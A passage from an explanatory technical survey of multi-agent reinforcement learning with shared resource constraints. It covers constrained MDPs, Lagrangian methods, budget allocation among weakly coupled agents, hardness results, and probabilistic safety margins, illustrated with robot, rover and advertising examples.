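# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with shared or coupled constraints: approaches, guarantees and exploration

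## What does it mean for learning agents to share a constraint?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, chargers, pieces of software) learn by trial and error how to act, guided by a numerical reward. In many applications, the agents share a limit. The electric cars on one street can together draw only as much power as the local cable carries, and all the advertisements in a campaign share one budget. Each car may draw a reasonable amount of power while the total still exceeds the cable's limit. Some car then has to draw less, but no car can determine which one from its own experience.

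Research on shared or coupled constraints has followed two models. Budget-coupled agents act in separate environments and are linked only by the resource they consume. Shared-environment agents act in the same environment. For example, two robots that draw on one battery store are budget-coupled while each cleans its own room. If they lift a table together, they also share an environment, and every move by one changes what the other has to do. In both cases the robots form a cooperative team.

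### One agent and one limit

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a cleaning robot the state could be the dirtiness of the room in five grades, and the four actions could be resting and cleaning at one of three speeds. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

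$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Some authors instead add up rewards over an episode of fixed length, or take the long-run average per step.

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$, here the charge the robot draws, and a limit $d$. The task is to maximise $V(\pi)$ subject to $V_c(\pi)\le d$, where $V_c$ is the same expected sum with costs in place of rewards. A constrained MDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

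The limit can make the best policy random. Suppose the room is always equally dirty, so that there is one state. Resting earns nothing and uses no charge, cleaning earns 1 and uses 3 units of charge, and the robot may use 1.5 units per step on average. Always cleaning breaks the limit and always resting earns nothing, but a robot that cleans with probability 0.5 at every step earns 0.5 per step on average and meets the limit exactly. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy, which one can compute backwards from the last step. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that this backward reasoning may fail under constraints, because the right action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs in the others.

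What replaces it is a change of variables. The occupation measure of a policy is the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair,

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 p_2(s,a)+\dots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The value then becomes a plain weighted sum, in the form that Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give it:

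$$V(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The cost takes the same form. An occupation measure must also balance, in that the time spent in a state has to match the time spent arriving there:

$$x(s')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,\rho(s'),$$

where $x(s')$ is the share of time spent in state $s'$, added up over all actions, and $\rho$ is the distribution of the starting state. Objective, limits and balance conditions are all linear in $x$, so a single agent's constrained MDP is a linear programme, and computers solve those in polynomial time. The policy follows by division, $\pi(a\mid s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

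The other tool is the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, this is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) interprets $\lambda$ as the price of the constraint and gives the usual update, $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(V_c(\pi)-d)$, with a small step size $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ cut off at zero. The update raises $\lambda$ when $V_c(\pi)$ exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it when there is slack. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$.

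In the coin example, cleaning is worth $1-3\lambda$ per step, so it is worthwhile only when $\lambda$ is below $1/3$. At $\lambda = 1/3$ the two actions tie, and the Lagrangian is worth 0.5 per step, the same as the best feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, so here it is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is always zero for a single agent if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. This guarantee does not extend to agents that randomise independently of one another. Even with no gap, the optimal $\lambda$ does not determine the policy. At $\lambda = 1/3$, always cleaning has the same Lagrangian value as tossing the coin, but it breaks the limit.

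### Separate rooms, or one table

Now let there be $N$ robots, each in its own room with its own state $s_i$ and action $a_i$. For budget-coupled agents, each robot's next state depends only on its own state and action, so the probability of a joint transition is the product of the robots' separate transition probabilities $P_i$. The team's reward is the sum of the robots' separate rewards $r_i$. Only the limit on their total cost connects them:

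$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(s_i,a_i)\le B.$$

The formal name is a weakly coupled MDP, and researchers call each component an arm. In *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026) allow several types of cost, each with a budget proportional to $N$ that must hold at every step. They also assume that every arm has an action with zero cost, so the robots can always stay within every budget by resting.

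Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, limit the long-run average of the total cost instead. With $V^i$ and $V^i_c$ now standing for agent $i$'s average reward and cost, the Lagrangian then comes apart into one term per agent:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[V^i(\pi^i)+\lambda\Big(\frac{B}{N}-V^i_c(\pi^i)\Big)\Big].$$

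Once the robots know the price, each can solve its own small problem and ignore the rest.

No such split is possible when the robots carry the table. The table's position and tilt are one shared state, and the next state depends on every robot's action, $s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)$. If one robot lifts fast while the other rests, the table tips, and both then use charge to right it. Each robot still chooses for itself, so the joint policy is a product policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i\pi^i(a^i\mid s)$.

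Papers add the constraint to this model in different ways. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses the simplest form of team constraint, with one non-negative cost that depends on the state and all the actions, and one budget per episode. Chen and colleagues average the agents' individual scores and put limits on the averages. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the MACPO algorithm, gives every agent its own costs and limits, and each cost depends only on the state and that agent's own action. Agents with individual limits still need to coordinate, because an action changes the next state and through it everyone else's later costs. In the paper's example, a car runs a red light. The other cars may be in no danger at that moment, but the traffic it causes can become a hazard soon after.

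| | Budget-coupled agents | Shared-environment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | Each agent's own, from its own state and action | One common state, from all the actions |
| Reward | Sum of separate rewards | Joint reward, or an average over the team |
| Constraint | Limit on the sum of the agents' costs | Limit on a team cost, or one limit per agent |
| With the multiplier fixed | $N$ separate MDPs | Still one joint problem |
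| The two robots | Clean separate rooms from one store | Carry one table |

Which model applies depends on how the agents interact. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues classify buildings on one power grid and vehicles that share a charging depot as budget-coupled. Traffic congestion does not fit this model because one vehicle's route changes the others' travel times. A delivery fleet could therefore fit the budget-coupled model while charging at night but not while driving in rush hour.

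### What kind of limit, and who can talk

The choice of method depends on more than the model. *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021), a survey of planning algorithms, sorts problems by a few further properties. The survey covers only agents that are independent apart from their shared resources and assumes their MDPs are known, but the same properties matter for agents that share an environment.

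One property is the span of time over which the limit applies. The cable that leads out of the battery store imposes an instantaneous constraint, and the charge inside the store imposes a budget constraint over a run of $h$ steps:

$$\sum_{i} c_i(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\le L\ \text{ at every } t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{h}\sum_{i} c_i(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\le L.$$

With a budget, the robots have to keep track of what is left, because a unit drawn in the morning is not available in the afternoon. With the cable, earlier use doesn't reduce the power available later, but there are $h$ separate limits, one per time step, and each can have its own price. A robot may then want to give up power at noon in exchange for power at six.

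Strictness is the property that most affects computation. A soft constraint has to hold in expectation, and a hard one in every possible course of events. Suppose both robots independently toss a coin to decide whether to clean, on a cable rated at 3 units. The expected draw is 3, so the soft constraint holds, but in one step out of four both robots clean and draw 6. A hard constraint rules this out, so the robots would have to take turns. De Nijs and colleagues note that a soft constraint is good enough when a brief overload may only warm the equipment, but not when it leads to a blackout. Hard constraints take more computing time. Soft limits fit into a linear programme of polynomial size, whereas the survey's programmes for dividing resources in advance under hard limits take, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of agents, the horizon and the number of consumption levels.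 An intermediate form, which Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) list among the standard ones in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, requires the total cost to stay under the limit with at least a stated probability.

The labels for constraints in this literature are unreliable, so the formula is a safer guide. For example, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues classify MACPO under per-step safety constraints, but the MACPO paper bounds an expected discounted sum over the whole run, which is a soft budget constraint.

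The time needed to resolve a conflict also depends on the number of resources. When the robots' intended actions would overload a single resource, a central arbiter can resolve the conflict in time proportional to the number of agents, according to the survey. With several resources, it generally has to solve a mixed-integer programme, which may take longer than one time step.

Finally, agents may or may not be able to communicate while they act. Robots that can talk are free to shift charge between them as the day unfolds. Robots that cannot must divide the store beforehand, and a robot whose room happens to stay clean then sits on charge the other could have used. Rescue parties in hostile terrain are in this position, and so are grid controllers when a power cut takes down the network they talk over. Silence combined with a hard limit is the most wasteful case, because each robot's share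 has to cover the worst that could happen to it. (The survey also separates agents that see the full state from agents that see only part of it.)

### Why not treat the team as one agent?

In principle, one could treat the whole team as a single agent with a joint state and a joint action and apply single-agent theory, but the joint table grows exponentially with the number of agents. A cleaning robot with five states and four actions has a table of 20 state-action pairs, and two such robots have a joint table of 400. In general, the joint table for $N$ agents has $(SA)^N$ entries, where $S$ and $A$ now denote the numbers of one agent's states and actions. For ten robots, that is $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$. Ten separate tables have only 200 entries in total, and if the robots and rooms are identical, the robots can share one table of 20.

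Wu and colleagues point out that learning a general MDP under the average-reward criterion takes a number of samples at least proportional to the number of state-action pairs, so a learner that ignores the team's structure needs data exponential in $N$. The number of state-action pairs also limits classical constrained-MDP solvers, even when the model is known. According to *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), exact methods for agents under a joint budget can handle a few dozen agents at most.

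Budget-coupled agents avoid this problem only in part, even though each has its own small MDP. As de Nijs and colleagues explain, a robot needs to know only whether enough power is left, not which of the others is drawing it. But how much will be left tomorrow depends on the state of every other room, so the optimal policy still conditions on the joint state. The 200-entry description is therefore an approximation, and its quality has to be proved. The robots carrying the table have no such description. The number of common states need not multiply with each added carrier, but the number of joint actions does. Ten robots with four actions each have about a million joint actions in every state.

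### Three kinds of guarantee

A policy's optimality gap is how far its reward falls below the best achievable reward. For large teams nobody can compute the best achievable reward, so researchers usually compare with an upper bound, the LP relaxation, which replaces a limit at every step with a limit on average. This bound can be higher than any policy can achieve. If the two robots in the coin example share a cable rated at 4 units and cleaning takes 3, only one robot can clean at a time and the team earns at most 1 per step. The relaxation only requires the average draw to stay within 4, so its bound is 4/3 per step. A team that takes turns is optimal but still appears to fall short by 1/3 per step. Results on optimality gaps often concern planning with a known model, as in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026).

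When the transition probabilities are unknown, sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs for its final policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best with a stated probability. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) distinguish relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, from strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit at all. For one agent with episodes of $H$ steps, they prove that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice in the relaxed case and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ in the strict case, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\zeta$ is the largest slack any policy can leave under the limit, so the strict bound becomes very large when $\zeta$ is small.

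Sample-complexity results also differ in how the learner gets its data. Many assume a generative model, which *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines as an oracle that returns an independent sample of the next state for any given state and action. With such a model, the robot can sample the result of fast cleaning in a filthy room without having been in one.

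Both measures leave out what happens during learning. Regret adds up the reward lost along the way, compared with the best feasible policy $\pi^*$, over $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_k)\big).$$

When regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode goes to zero. Under constraints, regret means little on its own, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best feasible one and push the sum below zero. It needs a second figure for constraint violation, and there are two ways to count that:

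$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. If the robots overdraw the store by 10 units on Monday and stay 10 under on Tuesday, the netted count on the left is 0 and the count on the right is 10. Netting is reasonable for a monthly electricity bill and useless for a fuse. Efroni and colleagues could bound the stricter count for the algorithms they built on linear programming, but only the netted one for their Lagrangian algorithms. A regret bound does not automatically yield a sample-complexity bound either: Liu and colleagues make the conversion for episodes of fixed length, while Wu and colleagues note that no general conversion exists for long-run averages.

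Regret and violation arise because a learner without a generative model has to explore. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain consequences to learn what they do, instead of taking actions that already look good. A robot learns how much charge the fastest speed uses by running at that speed. If the trial empties the store, the robot in the other room stops as well. In the table example, neither robot can learn alone what happens when both lift fast, so they have to try it at the same time.

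Safe exploration is the stronger requirement that the constraints hold throughout learning. Methods that achieve it usually rely on prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues cite work that assumes a known safe policy, or a known safe action in every state. Resting is such an action for robots that clean separate rooms, but it may not be for robots holding a table in the air.

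## How can a shared budget be divided among otherwise independent agents?

An agent coupled to others only through a shared budget can plan alone if it knows its own MDP and how much of the budget it may use. Setting that amount is harder, because the value of a share is what the agent would achieve with it, and calculating this requires solving the agent's MDP. The division and the plans therefore depend on each other. Planning methods for this problem assume that the transition probabilities are known; agents that have to learn them also need data.

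### Merge separate plans, or solve one programme

*Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues, 1998) addresses problems made up of many tasks that share a budget. It solves each task as a separate MDP for every amount of resources the task might receive, then uses heuristic rules to combine the solutions into one plan. The rules only approximate the best plan, but they make it possible to handle thousands of tasks, far more than any method that lists the joint states can.

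Dolgov and Durfee (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, put allocation and planning into a single optimisation problem instead. In their main example, a team of planetary rovers collects equipment from a base station before setting out. Each experiment requires certain tools, the station has only a few of each, and a rover can carry only so much weight. The occupation measure makes each rover's planning problem linear, as it does for any constrained MDP, but the tools do not fit in as an ordinary cost. A rover that drills once has to carry the drill just as a rover that drills all day does. Dolgov and Durfee therefore add a variable $\Delta^i_k$ that is 1 if rover $i$ takes tool $k$ and 0 if it doesn't:

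$$\sum_{s,a} n_{ak}\,y^i(s,a)\le\Delta^i_k,\qquad \sum_i\Delta^i_k\le C_k,\qquad \Delta^i_k\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $y^i$ is the rover's occupation measure, scaled so that the first sum never exceeds 1. The constant $n_{ak}$ is 1 if action $a$ requires tool $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_k$ is the number of copies of tool $k$ at the station. If the rover plans to use the tool at all, the first sum is positive, which forces $\Delta^i_k$ to be 1. A similar condition limits the weight of each rover's load.

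The result is a mixed-integer linear programme. Choosing tools under a weight limit contains the knapsack problem, so the whole task is NP-complete and may take exponential time. In experiments, however, Dolgov and Durfee found optimal plans for 15 rovers, each with 100 states and nine actions, in under 30 seconds on a PC of the time. A joint transition table for the same team would have needed about $10^{74}$ entries.

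These plans cannot be improved, because the rovers share nothing more once they have left with their tools. But the best allocation depends on where the agents start. In a small example with two agents and one unit each of two tools, the team's expected total is 0 if each agent has the tool that suits its starting state, and −10 if the agents swap starting states but keep their tools.

Unlike a drill, fuel gets used up as a rover drives. Dolgov and Durfee can add a limit on the team's expected fuel use to the same programme. Randomised policies may then do better than deterministic ones, as they did for the robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to clean.

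### What a budget is worth to one agent

For budgets that agents use up, *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) returns to the idea of solving each agent's problem for every possible share. It applies this idea to online advertising, modeling each customer as an MDP whose state records the customer's interest in a product. An advertiser with one budget pays for advertisements that may raise that interest.

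An ordinary constrained MDP has a fixed limit. In a budgeted MDP, the value is a function of both the state and the budget. With $t$ steps to go and deterministic policies, it follows from the value with $t-1$ steps to go:

$$V^t(s,b)=\max_{a,\,b'}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{t-1}\big(s',b'(s')\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b'(s')\le b.$$

The planner chooses an action and assigns a budget $b'(s')$ to each possible next state. These budgets only have to match the remaining budget on average, so one next state can receive more than is left and another less. Every state must also have an action that uses no budget, so that a plan exists even when the budget is zero.

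If cleaning takes 3 units, a robot with 2 units can do no more than a robot with none. The value of a deterministic policy therefore rises in jumps as the budget grows. Boutilier and Lu call a budget level useful if every smaller budget yields less value, and they show that each state has finitely many useful levels when the number of time steps is finite.

Randomising fills in the steps. A robot whose budget $b$ lies between two useful levels $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$ can follow the plan for the higher level with probability

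$$p=\frac{b-b_k}{b_{k+1}-b_k}$$

and the plan for the lower level otherwise. It then spends $b$ on average, and its expected value lies on the straight line between the two points. Sometimes it pays to skip a level altogether. If budgets of 0, 2 and 4 yield values of 0, 2 and 10, a fair coin toss between 0 and 4 also costs 2 on average but yields 5, so the level at 2 drops out. The surviving points form the upper edge of a convex hull. The value is therefore piecewise linear and concave in the budget, which means that each further unit adds at most as much as the one before.

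Concavity also makes the step from $V^{t-1}$ to $V^t$ easy to compute. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of budget to open a door, earns nothing, and finds a filthy room or a nearly clean one with equal probability. In the filthy room, the (budget, value) points are (0,0), (2,8), (4,12) and (6,13). In the nearly clean room, they are (0,0), (2,3) and (4,4). The line segments between neighbouring points have slopes, or value gained per unit of budget, of 4, 2 and 0.5 for the filthy room and 1.5 and 0.5 for the nearly clean one.

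Each room comes up half the time, so the planner halves the length and gain of each segment, then joins the segments in order of slope, steepest first. Without discounting, the value of opening the door is then a curve through (1,0), (2,4), (3,6), (4,7.5), (5,8) and (6,8.5). To find the value of the state, the planner repeats this for every action, pools the points and again keeps only the upper edge of the hull.

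With a budget of 4, the robot has 3 units left after opening the door. It plans to spend 4 units in the filthy room or 2 in the nearly clean one, an average of 3. To achieve the value of 7.5, a robot that finds the filthy room must spend the planned 4 units rather than limit itself to the remaining 3.

Each such backup can multiply the number of points by the number of actions times the number of possible next states. Boutilier and Lu therefore prune points that barely change the curve. On a model with 15 states, five actions and 50 steps, the exact computation took 1,055 seconds and left about 3,066 segments per state. Pruning during the first 45 backups and computing the last five exactly reduced this to 29 seconds and about 481 segments per state. The largest error was 0.21, at a point where the true value was 58.8.

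### Buying the best units first

Two robots now share a budget of 6 units. Agent 1 is in the filthy room and agent 2 in the nearly clean one, with the same points as before. The task is to choose budgets $b_1$ and $b_2$ that maximise the sum of the two values subject to $b_1+b_2\le 6$. Greedy allocation assigns units to the segment with the highest value per unit, then to the next highest, until the budget runs out.

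| Purchase | Value per unit | Total spent | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, from 0 to 2 units | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent 1, from 2 to 4 units | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Agent 2, from 0 to 2 units | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |

Agent 1 gets 4 units and agent 2 gets 2, for a total value of 15. An equal split of 3 units each yields values of 10 and 3.5, for a total of 13.5. The greedy method reaches 13.5 with only 5 units. The last of these goes to agent 2, which spends either 2 units or nothing with equal probability, an average of 1.

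Greedy buying is optimal here because the curves are concave. If they rose in steps, a segment with a poor return could come before a better one, and the method might never reach the better one. Boutilier and Lu prove the result by treating the division as a multiple-choice knapsack problem in which fractions are allowed. Dividing a budget among 1,000 customers took about 1.5 milliseconds, fast enough for an advertiser to plot total value against total budget and see where extra money is no longer worth spending.

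A Lagrangian gives the same division by subtracting a multiplier from each agent's return for every unit it uses. With any multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5, agent 1 does best with exactly 4 units and agent 2 with exactly 2. The greedy method finds a multiplier in this range by working down the list of slopes.

Lagrange multipliers are more convenient than value curves when there are many limits, such as a cable's limit at each hour of the day, because a value curve over 24 separate budgets would be unwieldy. In 2000, Yost and Washburn proposed a column generation method for this case. A linear programme keeps a list of policies for each agent and finds the best probabilities for choosing among them, subject to the limits on expected use. Its solution supplies a multiplier $\lambda_t$ for each limit. Each agent then solves its own MDP with reward $r-\lambda_t c$ and adds the resulting policy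 to its list. The linear programme gives a lower bound on the best value, the Lagrangian gives an upper bound, and the procedure stops when the two bounds are equal.

### A thousand customers

A greedy division limits each customer's average cost, but some customers will cost more than that average. Boutilier and Lu compared three ways to handle this. The expected-budget policy follows each customer's plan and lets individual customers exceed their shares. The capped policy never plans to spend more on a customer than remains of that customer's share. The third, adapted from Meuleau and colleagues, divides the remaining budget again at every step, based on the current states of all the customers.

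They first tested these policies on the small model with 15 states. The states range from no interest through searching to a purchase from the advertiser or a competitor, and the five actions are levels of advertising intensity. All 1,000 customers start in the same state. The values for the expected-budget policy are exact, and the others are averages over 100 runs.

| Total budget | Expected-budget policy | Reallocation at every step | Capped policy |
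|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 8,579 | 4,106 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 11,019 | 4,429 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 15,658 | 5,270 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 17,942 | 6,329 |

The cap reduces value by at least half because spending varies so much between customers. Spending averaged 10 per customer with a standard deviation of about 15, and nearly a third of customers went over 10. Even across 1,000 customers, these differences did not reliably cancel out. The expected-budget policy exceeded the total budget in 13 of 30 runs, by more than 3% in five of them and once by 11.7%. With reallocation, none of the 100 runs overspent, and the value was about the same or higher.

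The overruns matter more in some businesses than in others. De Nijs and colleagues consider it reasonable for an advertiser to meet its budget only on average, because the advertiser repeats the process many times.

The greedy division also earned 8 to 13% more than equal shares, depending on the budget, when Boutilier and Lu spread the customers evenly over 12 states.

Reallocation did worse on a second problem, built from a large advertiser's records of 3.6 million customer histories with 10 million events. The resulting MDP had 451,582 states, and its actions were to do nothing, send an email, or pay for a search or display advertisement. With 1,000 customers and a total budget of 15, the expected-budget policy had a value of 113,358, compared with 106,373 for equal shares and 99,236 for reallocation. With a budget of 25, reallocation lowered the value from 157,228 to 142,047.

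Reallocation again prevented overspending, whereas the expected-budget policy overspent in 14 of 50 runs. But staying within the budget cannot explain all of reallocation's loss. The capped policy also rarely overspent, by at most 0.16% with the budget of 25, and it earned almost exactly as much as the expected-budget policy. Boutilier and Lu note that the advertisements had little influence on these customers, which explains why the cap barely affected earnings but not why reallocation lowered them.

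### When one agent's luck matters to another

Boutilier and Lu do not claim that dividing the budget gives a jointly optimal policy, because one customer's plan cannot respond to what happens with another customer. Whether this lowers the total reward depends on the kind of budget limit.

Suppose two robots share 3 units of charge, enough to clean one room. Each robot's room is dirty with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and cleaning a dirty room is worth 10. If the robots must divide the charge in advance, the best they can do is give it all to one robot, for an expected value of 5. If they can talk, they can give the charge to a robot whose room is dirty. At least one room is dirty with probability 0.75, so the expected value is 7.5. If the limit applies only to their average use, each robot can clean whenever its own room is dirty. The expected value is then 10 and they use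 3 units on average, but with probability 0.25 both rooms are dirty and they need 6 units.

When the limit applies only to expected use, agents that share a budget gain nothing from knowing each other's states. Because their transitions are independent, each agent's occupation measure satisfies that agent's own balance conditions under any joint policy, even if the agents respond to one another. Separate policies with the same occupation measures therefore earn the same reward with the same expected use of the budget. Dividing a budget loses value only when the limit must hold in every run.

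This casts doubt on one figure in the results table. At a budget of 1,000, reallocation appears to beat the expected-budget policy by 4.5%, which Boutilier and Lu suggest is because it moved money to more promising customers. But moving money cannot make a method that never overspends better than the best policy that only has to meet the budget on average. The difference more likely comes from the computation, perhaps because reallocation starts a new 50-step lookahead at every step.

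When a limit must hold in every run, the best plan is hard to compute. De Nijs and Stuckey (2020), in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved that finding it is PSPACE-hard. That is, it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. This holds even if the agents are otherwise independent, each action uses either one unit or none, and only one limit applies at a time.

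De Nijs and Stuckey's proof turns a logical formula into a team of agents, one per variable. A typical formula is true if there is a value of $x_1$ such that for every value of $x_2$ there is a value of $x_3$ that makes every clause in a list true. Each agent in turn takes the value "true" or "false", by choice for a "there is" variable and by coin toss for a "for every" variable.

The clauses then come up one per step. At each step, every agent declares a value and receives a penalty of 1 if it differs from the value the agent settled on. Each declaration uses one unit of the resource unless it makes the clause true. With $n$ agents and a limit of $n-1$ units, at least one declaration must make the clause true. If none of the settled values does so, some agent has to declare a different value and be penalized. The best plan therefore has an expected value of 0 exactly when the formula is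 true.

One example formula requires $x_1$ or $x_2$ to be true, $x_2$ or $x_3$ to be true, and at least one of the three to be false. The team succeeds if the first agent chooses "true" and the third chooses the opposite of the second agent's coin toss. The third agent must therefore know the result of that toss, even though only the shared limit connects the two agents. Each agent in the construction has only three states and two actions, so the difficulty does not come from complicated individual problems.

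Agents that can communicate may avoid most of this work by starting with a plan that takes less computation and correcting it during execution. De Nijs and Stuckey start with a column-generation plan that meets the limits on average, and replan only if the next joint action would break a limit or if expected future use has moved too far from the forecast. After each replanning, they draw combinations of policies at random until one respects the current limit.

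In small tests with electric heaters on a shared power supply, this method earned very close to the optimal reward in a fraction of the computing time. Replanning at every step did worse on the heaters, because each new draw favours combinations that use little power. On a problem with rovers that may break down, frequent replanning raised the reward, probably because it moved resources from broken rovers to working ones.

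### Keeping overruns rare without communication

Agents that cannot communicate can still limit the risk of an overrun by planning for less than the real limit. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, calculate the safety margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about sums of independent quantities. Let $X_i$ be agent $i$'s actual use at a given step, which lies between 0 and a maximum $m_i$. For any margin $z>0$, the inequality states that

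$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i X_i\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i X_i\Big]+z\Big)\ \le\ \exp\Big(\frac{-2z^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated probability $\alpha$ and solving for $z$ gives a reduced limit $L^*$ for the plan:

$$L^*=L-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\sum_i m_i^2}.$$

If the agents' expected total use stays below $L^*$, their actual use exceeds $L$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Any method that handles limits on expected use, including column generation, can produce the plan.

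For 100 car chargers that draw at most 1 unit each, on a cable rated at 50, a tolerance of 5% reduces the limit to 37.8, a loss of about a quarter. For 10,000 chargers on a cable rated at 5,000, the reduced limit is about 4,878, a loss of 2.4%. The margin subtracted from the rating grows only with the square root of the number of agents, so it takes up a smaller share of the rating in a large team. For two chargers on a cable rated at 1, however, the margin is 1.73 units, which exceeds the entire rating.

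The guarantee covers each limit separately, so with 24 hourly limits and a tolerance of 5% each, it still permits more than one overload a day on average. It also requires the agents' use to be independent, which it is not when chargers all respond to the same cold evening.

Hoeffding's inequality does not use the distribution of resource use, so the margin is usually larger than necessary. De Nijs and colleagues therefore treat $L^*$ as a starting point. They simulate the plan many times, count the overruns, raise the limit if there are fewer than the tolerance allows, and plan again. This replaces the proven bound on the risk with an estimate from simulation.

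One test of the method used an artificial lottery in which, on average, one agent reaches a winning state and can use a single resource to claim a prize. A fixed division must assign the resource to one agent in advance, so its value as a fraction of the expected-use plan's value falls in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of agents $n$ grows. The adjusted limit kept a constant fraction of that plan's value at a bounded risk.

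In Boutilier and Lu's small advertising model with 1,000 customers, a plan that limited only expected spending exceeded the budget about half the time. Column generation computed this plan in less than a second. Adjusting the limit made violations much rarer with very little loss of value, but it took longer because it required repeated simulation and planning.

For small teams, Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, replaced the margin with an auction. In their tests with two rovers, the Hoeffding limit came to no more than 10% of the real one. In the auction, each agent submits several bids, and each bid states a number of units $k$, the expected reward from a plan for those units, and the probability $\varepsilon$ that the plan will use more than $k$. The auctioneer accepts at most one bid per agent and maximises the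 total reward. The accepted units must fit within the limit, and the chance that every agent stays within its own share must be high enough:

$$\prod_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of an overrun. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the auctioneer can solve a mixed-integer linear programme. Two agents that each have a 2.5% chance of going over just satisfy a tolerance of 5%. The condition is still somewhat cautious, because one agent's overrun may fit into what another leaves unused.

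The rovers could use a resource to move safely or accept the risk of moving without it. Planning for expected use broke the limit in 25 to 50% of runs, and planning over the joint states ran out of time with more than two rovers. The auction stayed close to the tolerance and earned more than the Hoeffding methods in small teams. On the advertising model with 1,000 customers and large budgets, column generation with an adjusted limit earned more than the auction. Gautier and colleagues limited the auction's bids to deterministic policies and multiples of ten units, which left part of the budget unused. The large number of customers also helped column generation by keeping total spending relatively close to its average.

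## How close to optimal are divided budgets when there are many agents?

Because total spending in a large team stays relatively close to its average, a division that meets the budget only on average should need few corrections to meet it at every step. Several papers use this idea to bound the optimality gap in weakly coupled MDPs with known transition probabilities. Since finding the best plan under hard limits is PSPACE-hard, they study policies that take polynomial time to compute and whose gap shrinks as the number of agents $N$ grows. The budgets grow in proportion to the team, so at every step the agents together may use at most $\alpha_k N$ units of resource $k$, with $\alpha_k$ fixed. The objective is the long-run average reward per agent.

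### One linear programme, one policy per agent

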